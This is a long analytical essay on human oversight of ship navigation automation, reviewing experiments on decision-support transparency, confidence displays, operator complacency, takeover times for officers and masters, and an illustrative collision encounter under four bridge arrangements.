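Critics of the word "complacency" object that using it blames operators for faults in the design. They have a strong case on Royal Majesty. The warning lasted one second, the screen was in another room, and the main alarm compared two estimates made from the same data. The owner had not bought the training STN Atlas offered. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. The NTSB included training and design in the probable cause but listed the officers' overreliance first.

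The British and Danish investigators lean further towards the critics. DMAIB attributes overreliance on ECDIS to the system's general reliability, and argues that admonishing officers for it is unlikely to work if the design causes it. A company that tells officers not to rely on a reliable system is asking them to ignore their own experience. Software that compares independent position sources and sounds an alarm when they disagree, as the NTSB recommended in 1997, would be more effective.

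Design does not excuse everything, however. No display made the second officer tell the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not, and this false report took away the master's chance to discover the error. If a company blamed design for every missed check, it would also have less reason to teach its officers to check, which they will still need to do when a new kind of fault appears.

The critics are right that "complacency" explains very little, because it doesn't explain why officers stopped checking or how to get them to start again. The term is still useful as a description if someone measures how often officers check and compares this with how often they should. For example, a master could count how many of the hourly positions on the chart came from a source other than GPS. The officers' testimony suggests that no positions did on Royal Majesty's last voyage before the grounding.

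## Does showing the reasoning help officers judge the advice?

An officer who has stopped checking a reliable system might start again if checking took less effort. Designers display a system's reasoning in the hope of this effect, and the second view depends on it. Experiments show that navigators understand a system better when they see more of its reasoning, but there is much less evidence that they catch more of its errors. Most of the evidence on catching errors comes from students doing simplified tasks, and in some of those experiments, seeing the reasons mostly made people more willing to agree with the system.

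### Understanding the plan

Van de Merwe and colleagues tested their layered displays on 34 navigators, who had to interpret the output of an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The researchers created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. They made four versions of the display, which differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs they showed.

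Navigators had better situation awareness when the display showed more of the system's reasoning, and their mental workload did not rise. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension whichever display they used. The exception was level 2 awareness, which here meant understanding the system's reasoning: complex traffic no longer reduced it when the display showed more of that reasoning. This is encouraging because officers are more likely to need the explanation in complex traffic. When only one other ship is near, they can usually work out the reason for a turn themselves.

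The drawback was that navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed the reasoning behind them. The researchers advise care in time-critical uses.

Workload stayed level, which is a little surprising. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed earlier experiments and found mixed results. In one experiment, people looked at the display for longer as it showed more, and in another they reported a higher workload, which the researchers attributed to the extra text. Other experiments found no change or a reduction in workload. Van de Merwe's displays rely heavily on colours, rings and short labels, which may be why they added so little work.

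However, an officer can understand a plan without noticing that it is wrong. With the false AIS signal, an officer could correctly answer every question about the system's plan and still be on course for a collision. To catch the error, the officer needs to compare the plan with something outside it, such as a compass bearing.

### What navigators make of a bare route

Testing a suggested route without reasons gives some idea of what the explanations add. In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) put seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, in a full bridge simulator. The students were to imagine working in a remote operations centre in charge of eight ships. When a ship's plan needed verifying, the student went to the bridge and had at least 60 seconds before a manoeuvre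 was necessary. A dotted red line on the ECDIS showed the suggested route, and the autopilot followed it unless the student intervened.

The students believed they were working with an AI, but an experienced navigator had drawn the routes beforehand. In four of the eight encounters, he had deliberately chosen a poorer route than he could have, though none led to a collision. Afterwards, two of the seven students said that no suggestion had been misleading. On average, the students rated the system 58 out of 100 for trustworthiness and 44 for their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions. The paper doesn't report how often they overrode the poorer routes, so the ratings are the only sign of whether they noticed them.

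In one of these encounters, two ships approached from starboard. The recommended route passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second, but students thought the system was recommending a turn to port to cross ahead of both. An officer who misreads a route like this may reject it for the wrong reason, or accept it without knowing what the ship will do next. A label on each ship showing whether own ship would pass ahead or astern would have cleared this up.

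Students found most single-ship suggestions self-explanatory, because they could look at the traffic and work out which collision rule applied. Five of the seven said the reasoning was much harder to follow when the system took more than one ship into account. All seven wanted a function that simulated how the manoeuvre would turn out, and four wanted to see which rules the system was applying.

In a 2025 simulator experiment, Madsen and colleagues gave nautical students and licensed navigators displays with labels, diagrams and simulations. They measured situation awareness with a standard technique, pausing the simulation and asking participants what was happening. Participants preferred the displays that supported level 3 awareness by showing how the encounter would develop. However, the added displays did not improve awareness at every level, and the researchers observed that participants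 tended to make decisions passively.

The navigators at Chalmers similarly preferred AIM's "play ahead" function. But a preview is accurate only if the positions it starts from are accurate. With the false AIS signal, it would show the other ship passing safely a mile away, and an officer might find that more convincing than a number. Officers may also watch the system's solution instead of working out their own, which could explain some of the passivity.

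### A figure for the system's confidence

A maker could instead display how likely the advice is to be right. In principle, this would show a busy officer which recommendations deserve a closer look. Pharmer and colleagues tested the idea in their second experiment, with 56 psychology students and almost the same collision-avoidance game as in their first. Half the students saw a percentage beside each recommendation, and the other half saw only the recommendation.

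This time the aid recommended the right direction in only 24 of the 32 encounters that needed a turn. It made more mistakes, and its confidence was lower, in the harder encounters, where turning left or right would leave similar distances between the ships.

| Difficulty | Encounters | Confidence on the display | How often the aid was right | How often students followed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
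| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Difficult | 12 | 65–69% | 58% | 64% |

The last column covers both groups. The researchers expected students to rely on the aid more when the problem was hard, but the students followed it less.

The confidence figure did not help. Students who saw it followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3% for those who did not. The difference was not significant, and the groups were small. The published standard errors give a rough 95% interval for the difference, from 8 percentage points fewer wrong recommendations followed with the figure to 26 points more, so it might have helped slightly or done considerable harm. Both groups followed about three-quarters of the right recommendations. The gap between following right and wrong advice was therefore smaller with the figure (16 points) than without it (23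 points), whereas a useful figure would widen it.

The percentages may be part of the problem. They varied by only 15 points, while the aid's real accuracy varied by 42, so they understated the difference between easy and hard encounters. Even the lowest percentage was above 50%, and when the choice is between left and right, a student with no opinion of their own should still follow advice that is 65% likely to be right. A low percentage could help only by making the student look more closely, and eight seconds left little time for that.

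After students in this experiment followed "wrong" advice, the ships passed 56 to 58 pixels apart on the screen, depending on which way the aid had told them to turn. After they rejected it, the ships passed only about 21 pixels apart. By these figures, rejecting bad advice cut the passing distance by almost two-thirds, which is odd because it should have made the encounter safer.

The scoring may explain some of this. The aid gave equal weight to passing distance, efficiency and the collision rules, and its advice counted as wrong if the opposite turn had the better total. Advice to turn left could therefore count as wrong because the turn crossed ahead of the other ship, even if it left more space. This explanation fits wrong advice to turn right less well. The rules favoured the right turn, so the left turn must have been better on distance or efficiency, and it is strange that students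 who turned left ended up so close to the other ship. Perhaps they turned too little, or rejected the advice mostly in encounters where either turn would have left little space.

The published figures may also contain a mistake. The table with these distances gives compliance rates of 45.9% for wrong advice to turn left and 53.8% for wrong advice to turn right. The text gives 56.6% for all wrong advice, but an average of the two rates cannot be higher than both.

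The 60.6% and 51.3% measure how often students followed wrong advice, meaning they accepted the option with the worse score. Following that advice in this game did not necessarily put them on course for a collision. If the distances are correct, a display that made students reject more of it would have brought the ships closer together. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a confidence figure helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones, but it is poor evidence about safety.

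### When an explanation persuades

Showing the reasons for advice can change how well people tell right advice from wrong, which researchers call sensitivity. It can also change how willing people are to accept advice in general, which researchers call bias. If only their willingness increases, people accept more right advice but also more wrong advice.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) separated these effects in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. The task was not maritime, but it resembled a choice between two manoeuvres. In each of 200 missions, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose one of two uncrewed vehicles, with a recommendation from an aid that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, students saw only how the aid weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the rest, they also saw how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions,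 such as rain, it had taken into account. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident", which they had learned in training meant 60% and 90% confidence.

| What students saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little of the reasoning | 86% | 72% |
| Full reasoning | 91% | 73% |
| "Somewhat confident" label | 87% | 74% |
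| "Highly confident" label | 91% | 64% |

The students made better decisions overall when they saw the aid's full reasoning. They decided about a second faster, felt less mental load and trusted the aid more. But almost all of the improvement came from accepting correct advice. In a hundred missions, they would accept about four more correct recommendations and reject practically no more incorrect ones. The display therefore did little to stop them from following bad advice, which is usually the more dangerous mistake at sea.

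Students could find the aid's errors by comparing the map with the chart of the aid's calculations. When the aid had overlooked a condition such as rain, the symbol for that condition appeared on the map but not on the chart. On a bridge, an officer would compare the ships on the system's display with the ships outside the window. A yacht missing from the display is easier to overlook than one shown in the wrong place.

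The confidence labels changed where students made mistakes, but students accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations in a hundred missions with or without them. The labels made students more suspicious when the aid was somewhat confident and less suspicious when it was highly confident. This is particularly worrying when someone fakes an AIS signal, because a system that trusts AIS may be most confident then. A confidence figure should fall when radar and AIS disagree, but showing the officer the disagreement would be more useful than showing the percentage.

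People may also examine the reasons less closely once they have seen an answer. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students a similar task, with and without recommendations. Students were worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate when the system also made a recommendation. This supports the fourth view's idea of withholding advice until the officer has formed a plan. However, recommendations made the students' decisions faster and more accurate overall, and the extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. A maker who removed the recommendation to keep officers alert could therefore get worse manoeuvres.

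Showing the reasoning sometimes makes little difference. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), people recruited online had to find which of six moving ships was hunting or shadowing their own. An aid highlighted the likeliest one and improved their accuracy. Half of them also read an explanation of why the aid had picked that ship, but this had limited effect on any part of their performance. This may be because people who are already tracking six ships have little attention left for a sentence of text.

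Despite these results, most studies find that people use advice more accurately when they can see the reasoning, according to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Some find no benefit, and one found a loss because people leaned towards agreeing. The kind of automation matters too. Based on experiments on plant control, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) recommends transparency for automation of individual components but urges caution about extending it to automation that acts more like an agent. A system that plans a ship's manoeuvres is closer to the second kind.

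The experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Van de Merwe and his colleagues measured whether navigators understood a system, and found that they did. Tatasciore and her colleagues measured whether people judged correctly when to accept a system's advice, and found that reasons helped when the advice was right. Neither result implies that an officer will notice a false position, because a system that starts from a false position can still give clear and consistent reasons.

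### Comparing the plan with an alternative

Officers often want to know why the system recommends one manoeuvre over another. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display to explain this. Their planner, like the one Christensen and colleagues described, scores simulated manoeuvres on objectives such as collision risk and obeying the COLREGs. The display compares the recommended manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn the other way. For each comparison, it shows the objective on which the recommended manoeuvre improves most.

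In the crossing encounter, the display might show that a 30° turn to starboard passes 1.55 miles from the other ship, while a 15° turn passes only 0.78 miles away. An officer can understand this quickly, but the method considers only objectives on which the system's own choice does better. If a badly tuned planner recommended a 30° turn to port, the display could correctly show that this also gives 1.55 miles, compared with 0.78 for the 15° starboard turn. It could leave out that the port turn takes own ship across the other ship's bow. A fairer version would also show the objective on which the alternative does best.

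Jose and his colleagues tried the display on four experienced mariners who held or had held senior deck officer certificates. Each watched recordings of four encounters involving an eight-metre boat, and could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the proposed manoeuvre. All four accepted it in both encounters with a single ship. When two ships approached head-on, three declined because they wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that would break a collision rule. The fourth found that the comparison made the proposal easier to accept. One mariner declined in the last encounter, with two crossing ships.

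These mariners did not accept every proposal that the display explained. It is impossible to tell whether they were right to decline, because the researchers did not score the proposals as good or bad and nobody saw the encounters without explanations. The participants liked having an alternative to compare, but were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide. Their answers about reacting quickly also suggested a higher workload, whereas workload did not rise in van de Merwe's experiment. One participant ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the track was clear enough, while another thought the explanations could save time when several ships were involved. The researchers suggest showing explanations on request, and warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

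Showing explanations on request would help an officer who is puzzled by a recommendation, but not one who sees nothing wrong with it. The unsuspecting officer is the most likely to follow bad advice.

### How mariners judge a manoeuvre

Mariners also judge a system by how the ship behaves. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people with varied maritime experience how much they trusted an autonomous ship as it dealt with a vessel approaching from starboard. Their trust grew slowly during routine navigation, dropped sharply while the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. They trusted the ship more when it followed the collision rules and acted at a suitable time, and less when it acted very early or at the last moment.

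This is a sensible way to judge a manoeuvre, and it would catch a turn that crosses ahead of another ship for no good reason. But it would miss the error caused by the false AIS signal, because the system then holds course past a ship that seems to be a mile clear, which breaks no rule and looks like good timing.

The 2026 Antwerp survey, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, has a similar gap. Mariners mostly disagreed that the assistant's output was hard to understand, but its advice was always correct, so their answers don't show whether an officer would catch a mistake. A statistical analysis also found three separate factors behind their answers about the explanations, rather than one, so a maker who reports a single average score for "explanation quality" may be combining several different opinions.

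### The experiment that would settle it

No published maritime experiment seems to have given licensed officers dangerously wrong advice and compared how often they rejected it with and without the reasoning. To give shipowners the comparison they need, researchers would have officers stand ordinary watches in a full bridge simulator, long enough to get used to good advice before the system recommended something that leads to a collision or a very close pass. The researchers would have to define "wrong" as unsafe to avoid the puzzle in Pharmer's results.

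One group would see the recommendation alone, and another would see it with the system's reasons. A third should see the recommendation beside separate radar and AIS symbols, because evidence the officer can check may work better than reasons. The researchers would count how often each group rejected the bad advice and how often it rejected good advice, because a display that made officers reject everything would look like a success if only the first were counted. They would also record passing distances and decision times.

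The errors should be of two kinds. In the first, the display would include a detail that officers could see was wrong, such as a "cargo ship" label on a vessel whose lights, visible from the window, show it is a trawler. In the second, the displayed reasons would be consistent but false, as with the AIS signal. Officers may well do better in the trawler case, since the label gives them something specific to check.

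Such an experiment would need far more officers than earlier experiments have had. Suppose half of the officers catch a particular error without seeing the AI's reasoning, and 70% catch it when they see the reasoning. The researchers would need about 90 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assuming each officer encounters the error once. Testing two displays with one kind of error would therefore take about 180 officers, compared with the 34 navigators in van de Merwe's experiment. Several maritime academies could share the work by running the same scenarios.

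If seeing the reasons helped officers catch the mislabelled trawler without making them reject more good advice, companies would have a solid argument for the second view's displays. If the reasons helped officers catch the trawler but not the false AIS signal, the displays would still be worth having, but only alongside an automatic comparison of radar and AIS.

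## Can officers use advice, or take over, when the watch is hardest?

Officers need time to read a system's reasons, and they have the least time in fog, heavy traffic or a narrow channel. Most experiments with advice systems have used calm water and two or three ships. The fullest test aboard a working merchant ship seems to be one done more than twenty years ago on an oil tanker in Alaska. Its results suggest that crews may use an adviser most in the conditions where it is least helpful.

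### A piloting adviser on the Exxon Benicia

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989 and caused a large oil spill, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute developed the Shipboard Piloting Expert System for Exxon tankers on the same route. Expert systems are an older kind of AI than the neural networks in today's camera systems, and apply rules that programmers write from specialists' knowledge. This one ran on the electronic chart display of the Exxon Benicia, which was almost 300 metres long. It used data from the ship's navigation equipment to recommend courses, times to turn and changes to the voyage plan, and explained its recommendations in text. If another ship was a collision risk, the system flashed an icon on the chart and sounded an alarm.

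*Human performance and embedded intelligent technology in safety-critical systems* (Grabowski and Sanborn, 2003) compared voyages with the system and voyages with the ordinary bridge display alone. The trial lasted two years and covered 16 voyages, each with a 12-hour passage through Prince William Sound into Valdez and another out. The researchers divided each passage into eight legs and collected data on 247 of the 256 legs, losing the rest to heavy weather. They counted 91 participants: 48 mates (the deck officers below the master), 29 masters and 14 pilots.

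They graded every leg by "voyage stress", which describes the conditions, not the crew's feelings. A low-stress leg had clear visibility, working equipment and no traffic, wind or ice. A leg with one difficulty was medium-stress, and a leg with several at once was high-stress. The table gives the main results, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the system had no effect.

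| Measure | Low stress (110 legs) | Medium stress (98 legs) | High stress (39 legs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the planned track | Smaller with the system (0.82) | Smaller without it (0.09) | Smaller without it (0.05) |
| CPA of other ships | Smaller with the system (0.03) | Smaller with the system (0.06) | Smaller without it (0.14) |
| Number of engine orders | Fewer with the system (0.12) | Fewer without it (0.70) | Fewer without it (0.81) |
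| Messages to people off the ship | Fewer with the system (0.67) | Fewer without it (0.09) | Fewer without it (0.21) |
| Touches on the screen | Fewer with the system (0.63) | More with the system (0.02) | More with the system (0.05) |

The researchers counted lower figures as better on the first four measures. By that standard, crews did better on every measure with the system in easy conditions and worse in hard ones, although they touched the screen more there. Their track-keeping and passing distances also varied less with the system on low-stress legs and more on high-stress legs. One master found the system helpful "when he had time to absorb all of its information", but less so when he needed something critical quickly.

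Mates reported a higher workload with the system than without it, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Mates also reported significantly more time pressure than masters, and needed more effort to use the system. The gap between ranks matters because the master could leave the bridge during the 12-hour passage, sometimes leaving the mate as the only person using the system. Pilots also reported more physical work than masters, but they had just climbed a rope ladder to board.

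### Problems with the trial

The scoring of CPA is hard to defend, because a closer pass is normally more dangerous when the aim is to avoid a collision. Earlier studies of ship automation had treated a small CPA as a sign that a ship was keeping to its track, which makes some sense for a tanker with little room to swing wide. If a larger CPA is better, the system made things worse in easy and medium conditions and perhaps slightly better in hard ones. The main remaining evidence of a benefit in easy conditions would then be that crews were more consistent.

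Only 39 legs were high stress, 21 of them with the system, because after the Valdez spill Exxon encouraged its crews to avoid such conditions. Only three participants, a master and two mates, had a voyage classified as high stress. Grabowski and Sanborn state that they cannot draw statistical conclusions about high stress from the data.

They also call several results significant that have p-values near 0.09, whereas most researchers require 0.05 or less. Two of the twelve comparisons in the first four rows meet that standard. One is the doubtful CPA result, and the other depends on the 39 hard legs. Even these p-values are probably too small, because legs of the same voyage often had the same crew, so a single bad voyage could have affected eight or sixteen legs. The count of 91 people is also surprisingly high for 16 voyages of one ship, so it may include some people more than once.

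Crews knew which system they had because the researchers told the master before each voyage. They may have touched the new system's screen out of curiosity, but curiosity would not explain why they did so mainly on the harder legs. The system may have produced more alerts on those legs for them to deal with. Nobody recorded what the crews were looking for or which recommendations they followed, so the touches don't show that anyone relied on the advice.

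The trial therefore only weakly supports the idea that advice fails under pressure, and a newer experiment gives some evidence against it. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 navigators and video gamers supervise simulated vessels remotely and intervene in critical events. Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds to act. They did worse with less time, with three vessels instead of one, and without a decision support system. So advice can help people who have a minute or less, at least when they are remote operators dealing with one event that needs action. The benefit could still be much smaller with 20 seconds than with 60, because an average across both would not show the difference.

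How much the user has to read probably matters too. The Exxon system's text, alerts and explanations were useful to a master with time to study them. A mate alone in the Valdez Narrows, a channel half a mile wide, might have found a heading and a passing distance more useful.

### What an officer misses while the autopilot steers

An officer who isn't steering may know less about the traffic when the advice arrives. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues tested this in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (2023) with 16 students in Berlin, none of whom had a nautical licence. Each student took a simulated 75-metre coastal ship through the Isefjord in Denmark, steering one route with a joystick and letting the autopilot follow another. Half of them also had frequent extra tasks, such as memorising a four-digit number when a phone rang,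 and the other half had a few simple ones. The researchers paused the simulator three times on each route to ask the students about the situation.

Both the autopilot and the extra tasks reduced situation awareness. Students did worst with both at once, so there was no sign that the autopilot made up for the extra work by freeing their attention. But with eight students in each workload group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of this kind.

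The largest loss was in level 3 awareness, projecting what will happen next. But both level 3 questions were about the route, specifically the distance to the next waypoint and how the ship would change course there. Someone needs to know this when steering by hand but not when on autopilot. A student could easily forget the next waypoint and still foresee that a ferry would pass too close.

Another result is more relevant to collisions. With the autopilot on, students were worse at saying how many vessels were within half a mile, even though the chart display showed those vessels in bright red. They were better at recalling the buildings ashore, so they apparently had spare attention but used it to look at the scenery. Trained officers may have stronger habits of watching other ships, although Müller-Plath and colleagues report that their earlier work found no systematic differences between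 students and professionals. If officers behave at all like the students, even an officer already on the bridge will need some time to catch up before taking over.

### Trust in the middle of a turn

Song and colleagues found that 26 seafarers trusted an autonomous ship slightly less during its manoeuvre. Their average trust ratings stayed between 3.62 and 3.94 on a seven-point scale across the five stages of the encounter. Their trust fell more clearly when the ship turned to port for a vessel on its starboard side, even though this also avoided a collision.

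A drop in trust during the turn may be useful if it makes the supervisor check the other ship, but it is dangerous if it leads them to cancel a good turn halfway. Suppose own ship in the crossing encounter has been on its new course of 030° for two minutes when the officer loses confidence and steers north again. The ships would then pass 0.22 miles apart instead of 1.55, and the officer would have less than fifteen minutes to correct the mistake.

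The experiment can't show which of these would happen, because participants only watched. An experienced ship operator was secretly steering the "autonomous" ship, and participants rated each stage from memory after the run. Trust stayed high and fairly steady among the least experienced seafarers, while among those with more than eight years at sea it started lower and gradually fell. This would be a concern if it held generally, since junior officers often stand watches without a senior officer beside them, but only five participants had less than five years' experience.

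### Taking over without warning

Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond*, tested how navigators take over with no preparation. They hid a simulator's display behind a whiteboard, then removed the whiteboard and had students, officers and captains avoid another vessel. The students and officers who avoided a collision responded fairly quickly. They judged that they had too little time to understand the situation, so they first tried to gain time and distance. The captains took longer because they worked out what was happening before they acted.

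Reaction time is therefore a poor measure of how well an officer takes over. A company that timed only the first helm order might conclude that its captains were the worst people to call. A companion paper, *Characteristics of Actions Taken by Navigators in Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2025), examined what people did before that first action. Students looked around diligently but did not gather enough information to avoid a collision. Captains spent a larger share of their observation on the radar than the other groups did, and the officers who avoided a collision looked at it for a relatively long time at each glance.

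Slowing down to gain time, which Rule 8 allows, is often sensible. If own ship could instantly halve its speed at a range of six miles, the TCPA would rise only from 17 to 20 minutes, but the CPA would increase from zero to 1.9 miles. A real ship slows much more gradually, and an officer who has just arrived may not yet know whether another vessel is close behind.

### Masters called to the bridge

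Ships already have a routine for taking over at short notice, in which the officer of the watch calls the master to the bridge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners about such calls. Thirty-eight had received emergency calls, an average of about 11 each over their careers. The threat of a collision was the most common reason, ahead of technical faults, heavy traffic and bad weather.

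The masters estimated that reaching the bridge and understanding the situation took them an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. Those with longer careers did not give shorter estimates.

| | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to arrive, understand and take over | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Average time available | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

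The spread of these answers matters more for safety than the averages. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest time given was ten. A system that allowed three minutes would call these masters too late.

The figures come from memory, and people are bad at remembering how long things took in a crisis. It is also unclear whether the figures include the walk to the bridge. Masters estimated the time to reach the bridge and understand the situation, but Wróbel and colleagues later write that the figure leaves out the walk. If so, the real times are longer.

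The masters also had help from the officer of the watch, which an officer called to an empty bridge would lack. Across 37 of the most stressful calls, they rated that officer's handover as fully effective in 27, and the bridge's alarms and messages as fully effective in only 18. A colleague already on the bridge can quickly explain, for example, that a fishing boat has changed course twice, and can start slowing the ship before the master arrives.

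### How many minutes a call must allow

The earlier example of an unattended bridge assumed that a call must come 20 minutes before the closest approach. The survey and the geometry of the turn allow a more careful estimate.

The time own ship needs to get clear depends on the size of the turn. When two ships with equal speeds are on a collision course, as in the crossing encounter, a turn of angle θ at distance d gives a CPA of d × sin(θ/2). To pass at distance D, own ship must therefore be on its new course while the TCPA is still at least

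D / (V × sin(θ/2)),

where V is the closing speed. For a one-mile pass, a 30° turn and the 21.2 knots of the crossing encounter, this is 0.18 hours, or 11 minutes. A 60° turn needs only about six.

Eyes take about ten minutes in the dark to gain a good part of their night sensitivity, and half an hour or more to gain all of it. Under international watchkeeping rules, a relieving officer must not take over until their eyes have fully adjusted, but officers may not know how long this takes. *Situational awareness preparation in maritime navigational watch handover*, a master's thesis based on interviews with six navigators, suggests that they did not know how long it takes to gain either night vision or situation awareness. Their preparation for a watch also varied a good deal.

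The table compares an officer who is awake by day with one who is asleep at night. The first two steps of the daytime column match the three minutes in the survey. The officer's other times and the two minutes for the ship to settle on its new course are assumptions, which a company would have to replace with measurements from its own ships.

| Step | Awake, by day | Asleep, at night |
| --- | --- | --- |
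| Reach the bridge | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Understand the traffic, while the eyes adapt at night | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Decide | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Ship settles on its new course | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| TCPA still needed for a 30° turn to give a one-mile pass | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| TCPA when the system must call | 17 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Distance in the crossing encounter | 6 miles | 9.9 miles |

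The daytime officer has just enough time if the call comes at six miles, where the crossing encounter begins. The sleeping officer would need the call eleven minutes earlier. The 20 minutes assumed earlier would be too short for that officer, even allowing only ten minutes for the eyes to adapt to the dark, which gives only partial night vision. A master who took ten minutes to arrive and understand the situation, like the slowest in the survey, would need 24 minutes by day.

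By the same arithmetic, the survey's averages leave a smaller margin. Suppose the 8.1 minutes available in the most stressful calls was the TCPA in the crossing encounter. If the master took three minutes to arrive and understand the situation and one to decide, and the ship took two to settle on its course, the two vessels would by then be about 0.7 miles apart. With a 30° turn, they would pass only 0.18 miles apart, or roughly 340 metres. The masters may instead have meant the time until they had to act, which would have given them a larger margin.

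An officer can recover about five minutes by turning 60° instead of 30°, if there is enough sea room. A company could also have the on-call officer sleep next to the bridge and keep the route there dimly lit. Both measures are more practical than relying on officers to wake up faster.

### The cost of calling early, and what to do when it is too late

Calling earlier brings more unnecessary calls. A circle with a radius of 9.9 miles covers 2.7 times as much sea as one with a radius of six miles, so it will usually contain more ships. Predictions are also less accurate at that range. A five-degree error in the other ship's tracked course moves the CPA by a quarter of a mile at six miles and by more than 0.4 miles at 9.9. Many of the ships that trigger a call would have given way in good time anyway. Officers may then silence the calls, as many do with ECDIS alarms.

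The system could make a call more useful by preparing the officer for the situation outside. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, sketches a display for an operator ashore who has lost track of the ship. It shows the type of problem, the weather, the rule that applies, the system's planned action and a countdown to that action. He also proposes giving the system a "readiness level" for how quickly its operator can respond. On a ship, the system could allow an officer 17 minutes when working in the office and 28 when asleep. The display is a concept, and the paper reports no test of it.

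Porathe insists that automation must never hand the ship to an unprepared operator. The system therefore needs a safe action for when nobody responds in time, but an action that is safe in one place can be dangerous in another. In 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky lost propulsion in a storm close to the Norwegian coast and, at the worst point, was about ten minutes from grounding. According to Porathe's reconstruction, written before the final accident report, the diesel generators shut down automatically to prevent damage when their oil ran low, and nobody on the bridge had a chance to postpone the shutdown until the ship reached shelter. A collision-avoidance system that always stopped the ship when the officer failed to respond could be similarly dangerous in a busy traffic lane.

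A time budget also can't allow for a danger that appears late. Another ship may be due to pass well clear until it turns towards own ship at four miles. In the geometry of the crossing encounter, that leaves eleven minutes, but even the officer who is awake by day would need seventeen for a one-mile pass with a 30° turn. Where ships often change course at such distances, as they do near ports, in straits and around fishing fleets, the officer has to be on the bridge and following the traffic before any danger triggers a call from the system.

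## Designing and testing the watch: one encounter under four arrangements

A danger that has been there all along can also appear late because nobody has detected it. Adding one such danger to the crossing encounter lets us compare the four views over the same few minutes. The details are invented for illustration, and the comparison again assumes that ships turn and change speed instantly.

### A fishing boat on the new course

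On a clear, windy afternoon, own ship steers north at 15 knots. A cargo ship approaches from 045°, six miles away and 17 minutes from collision. A small wooden fishing boat is stopped with its nets out, 2.7 miles away on a bearing of 022°.

The boat has no AIS and is far below the 300 gross tonnage at which IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V* (2002) starts to require it. Its radar echo comes and goes among the echoes from the waves, so the tracking software has not accepted it as a target. Salt spray has blurred the camera covering the starboard bow, which will not detect the boat until it is one mile away. A person with binoculars could see it from minute 2, when it is 2.2 miles away.

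The system recommends a 30° turn to starboard at minute 3. The boat will then be two miles away, exactly on the new course of 030°.

| Action at minute 3 | Passing distance from the cargo ship | Passing distance from the fishing boat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold course and speed | 0 | 1 mile |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.3 miles | 0 |
| Turn 60° to starboard | 2.5 miles | 1 mile |
| Halve the speed | 1.6 miles | 1 mile |

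The system can calculate only the middle column. On that column alone, the 30° turn is good advice, because it takes own ship well clear of the cargo ship with a modest change of course. But it would also bring own ship to the boat at minute 11.

### The same minutes on four bridges

The next table follows a run in which nobody notices the boat before the camera does.

| Minute | Officer decides, system advises | Officer supervises an open plan | Officer is on call | Officer judges first |
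| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The screen highlights the turn to 030° | The screen shows the turn, the rule behind it and the planned track | An alarm calls the officer from the ship's office | An alert marks the cargo ship but gives no advice |
| 1 to 2 | The officer checks the cargo ship's bearing and accepts the turn | The officer reads the display and finds no reason to intervene | The officer reaches the bridge and studies the traffic | The officer enters a plan, which is also a turn to 030° |
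| 3 | The ship turns | The system turns the ship | The officer is deciding what to do | The system displays the same turn, and the officer makes it |
| 4 | The officer watches the cargo ship | The officer watches the cargo ship | The officer turns to 030° | The officer watches the cargo ship |
| 7 | The camera detects the boat a mile ahead | The same, and the system plans a new turn | The same as with an advisory system | The same, and the system shows its advice at once |

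At minute 7 the officer has about four minutes left. Turning another 30° to starboard would clear the boat by half a mile and take own ship further from the cargo ship. Turning back to port would also clear the boat by half a mile, but would bring own ship within 0.45 miles of the cargo ship. A startled officer could easily turn the wrong way.

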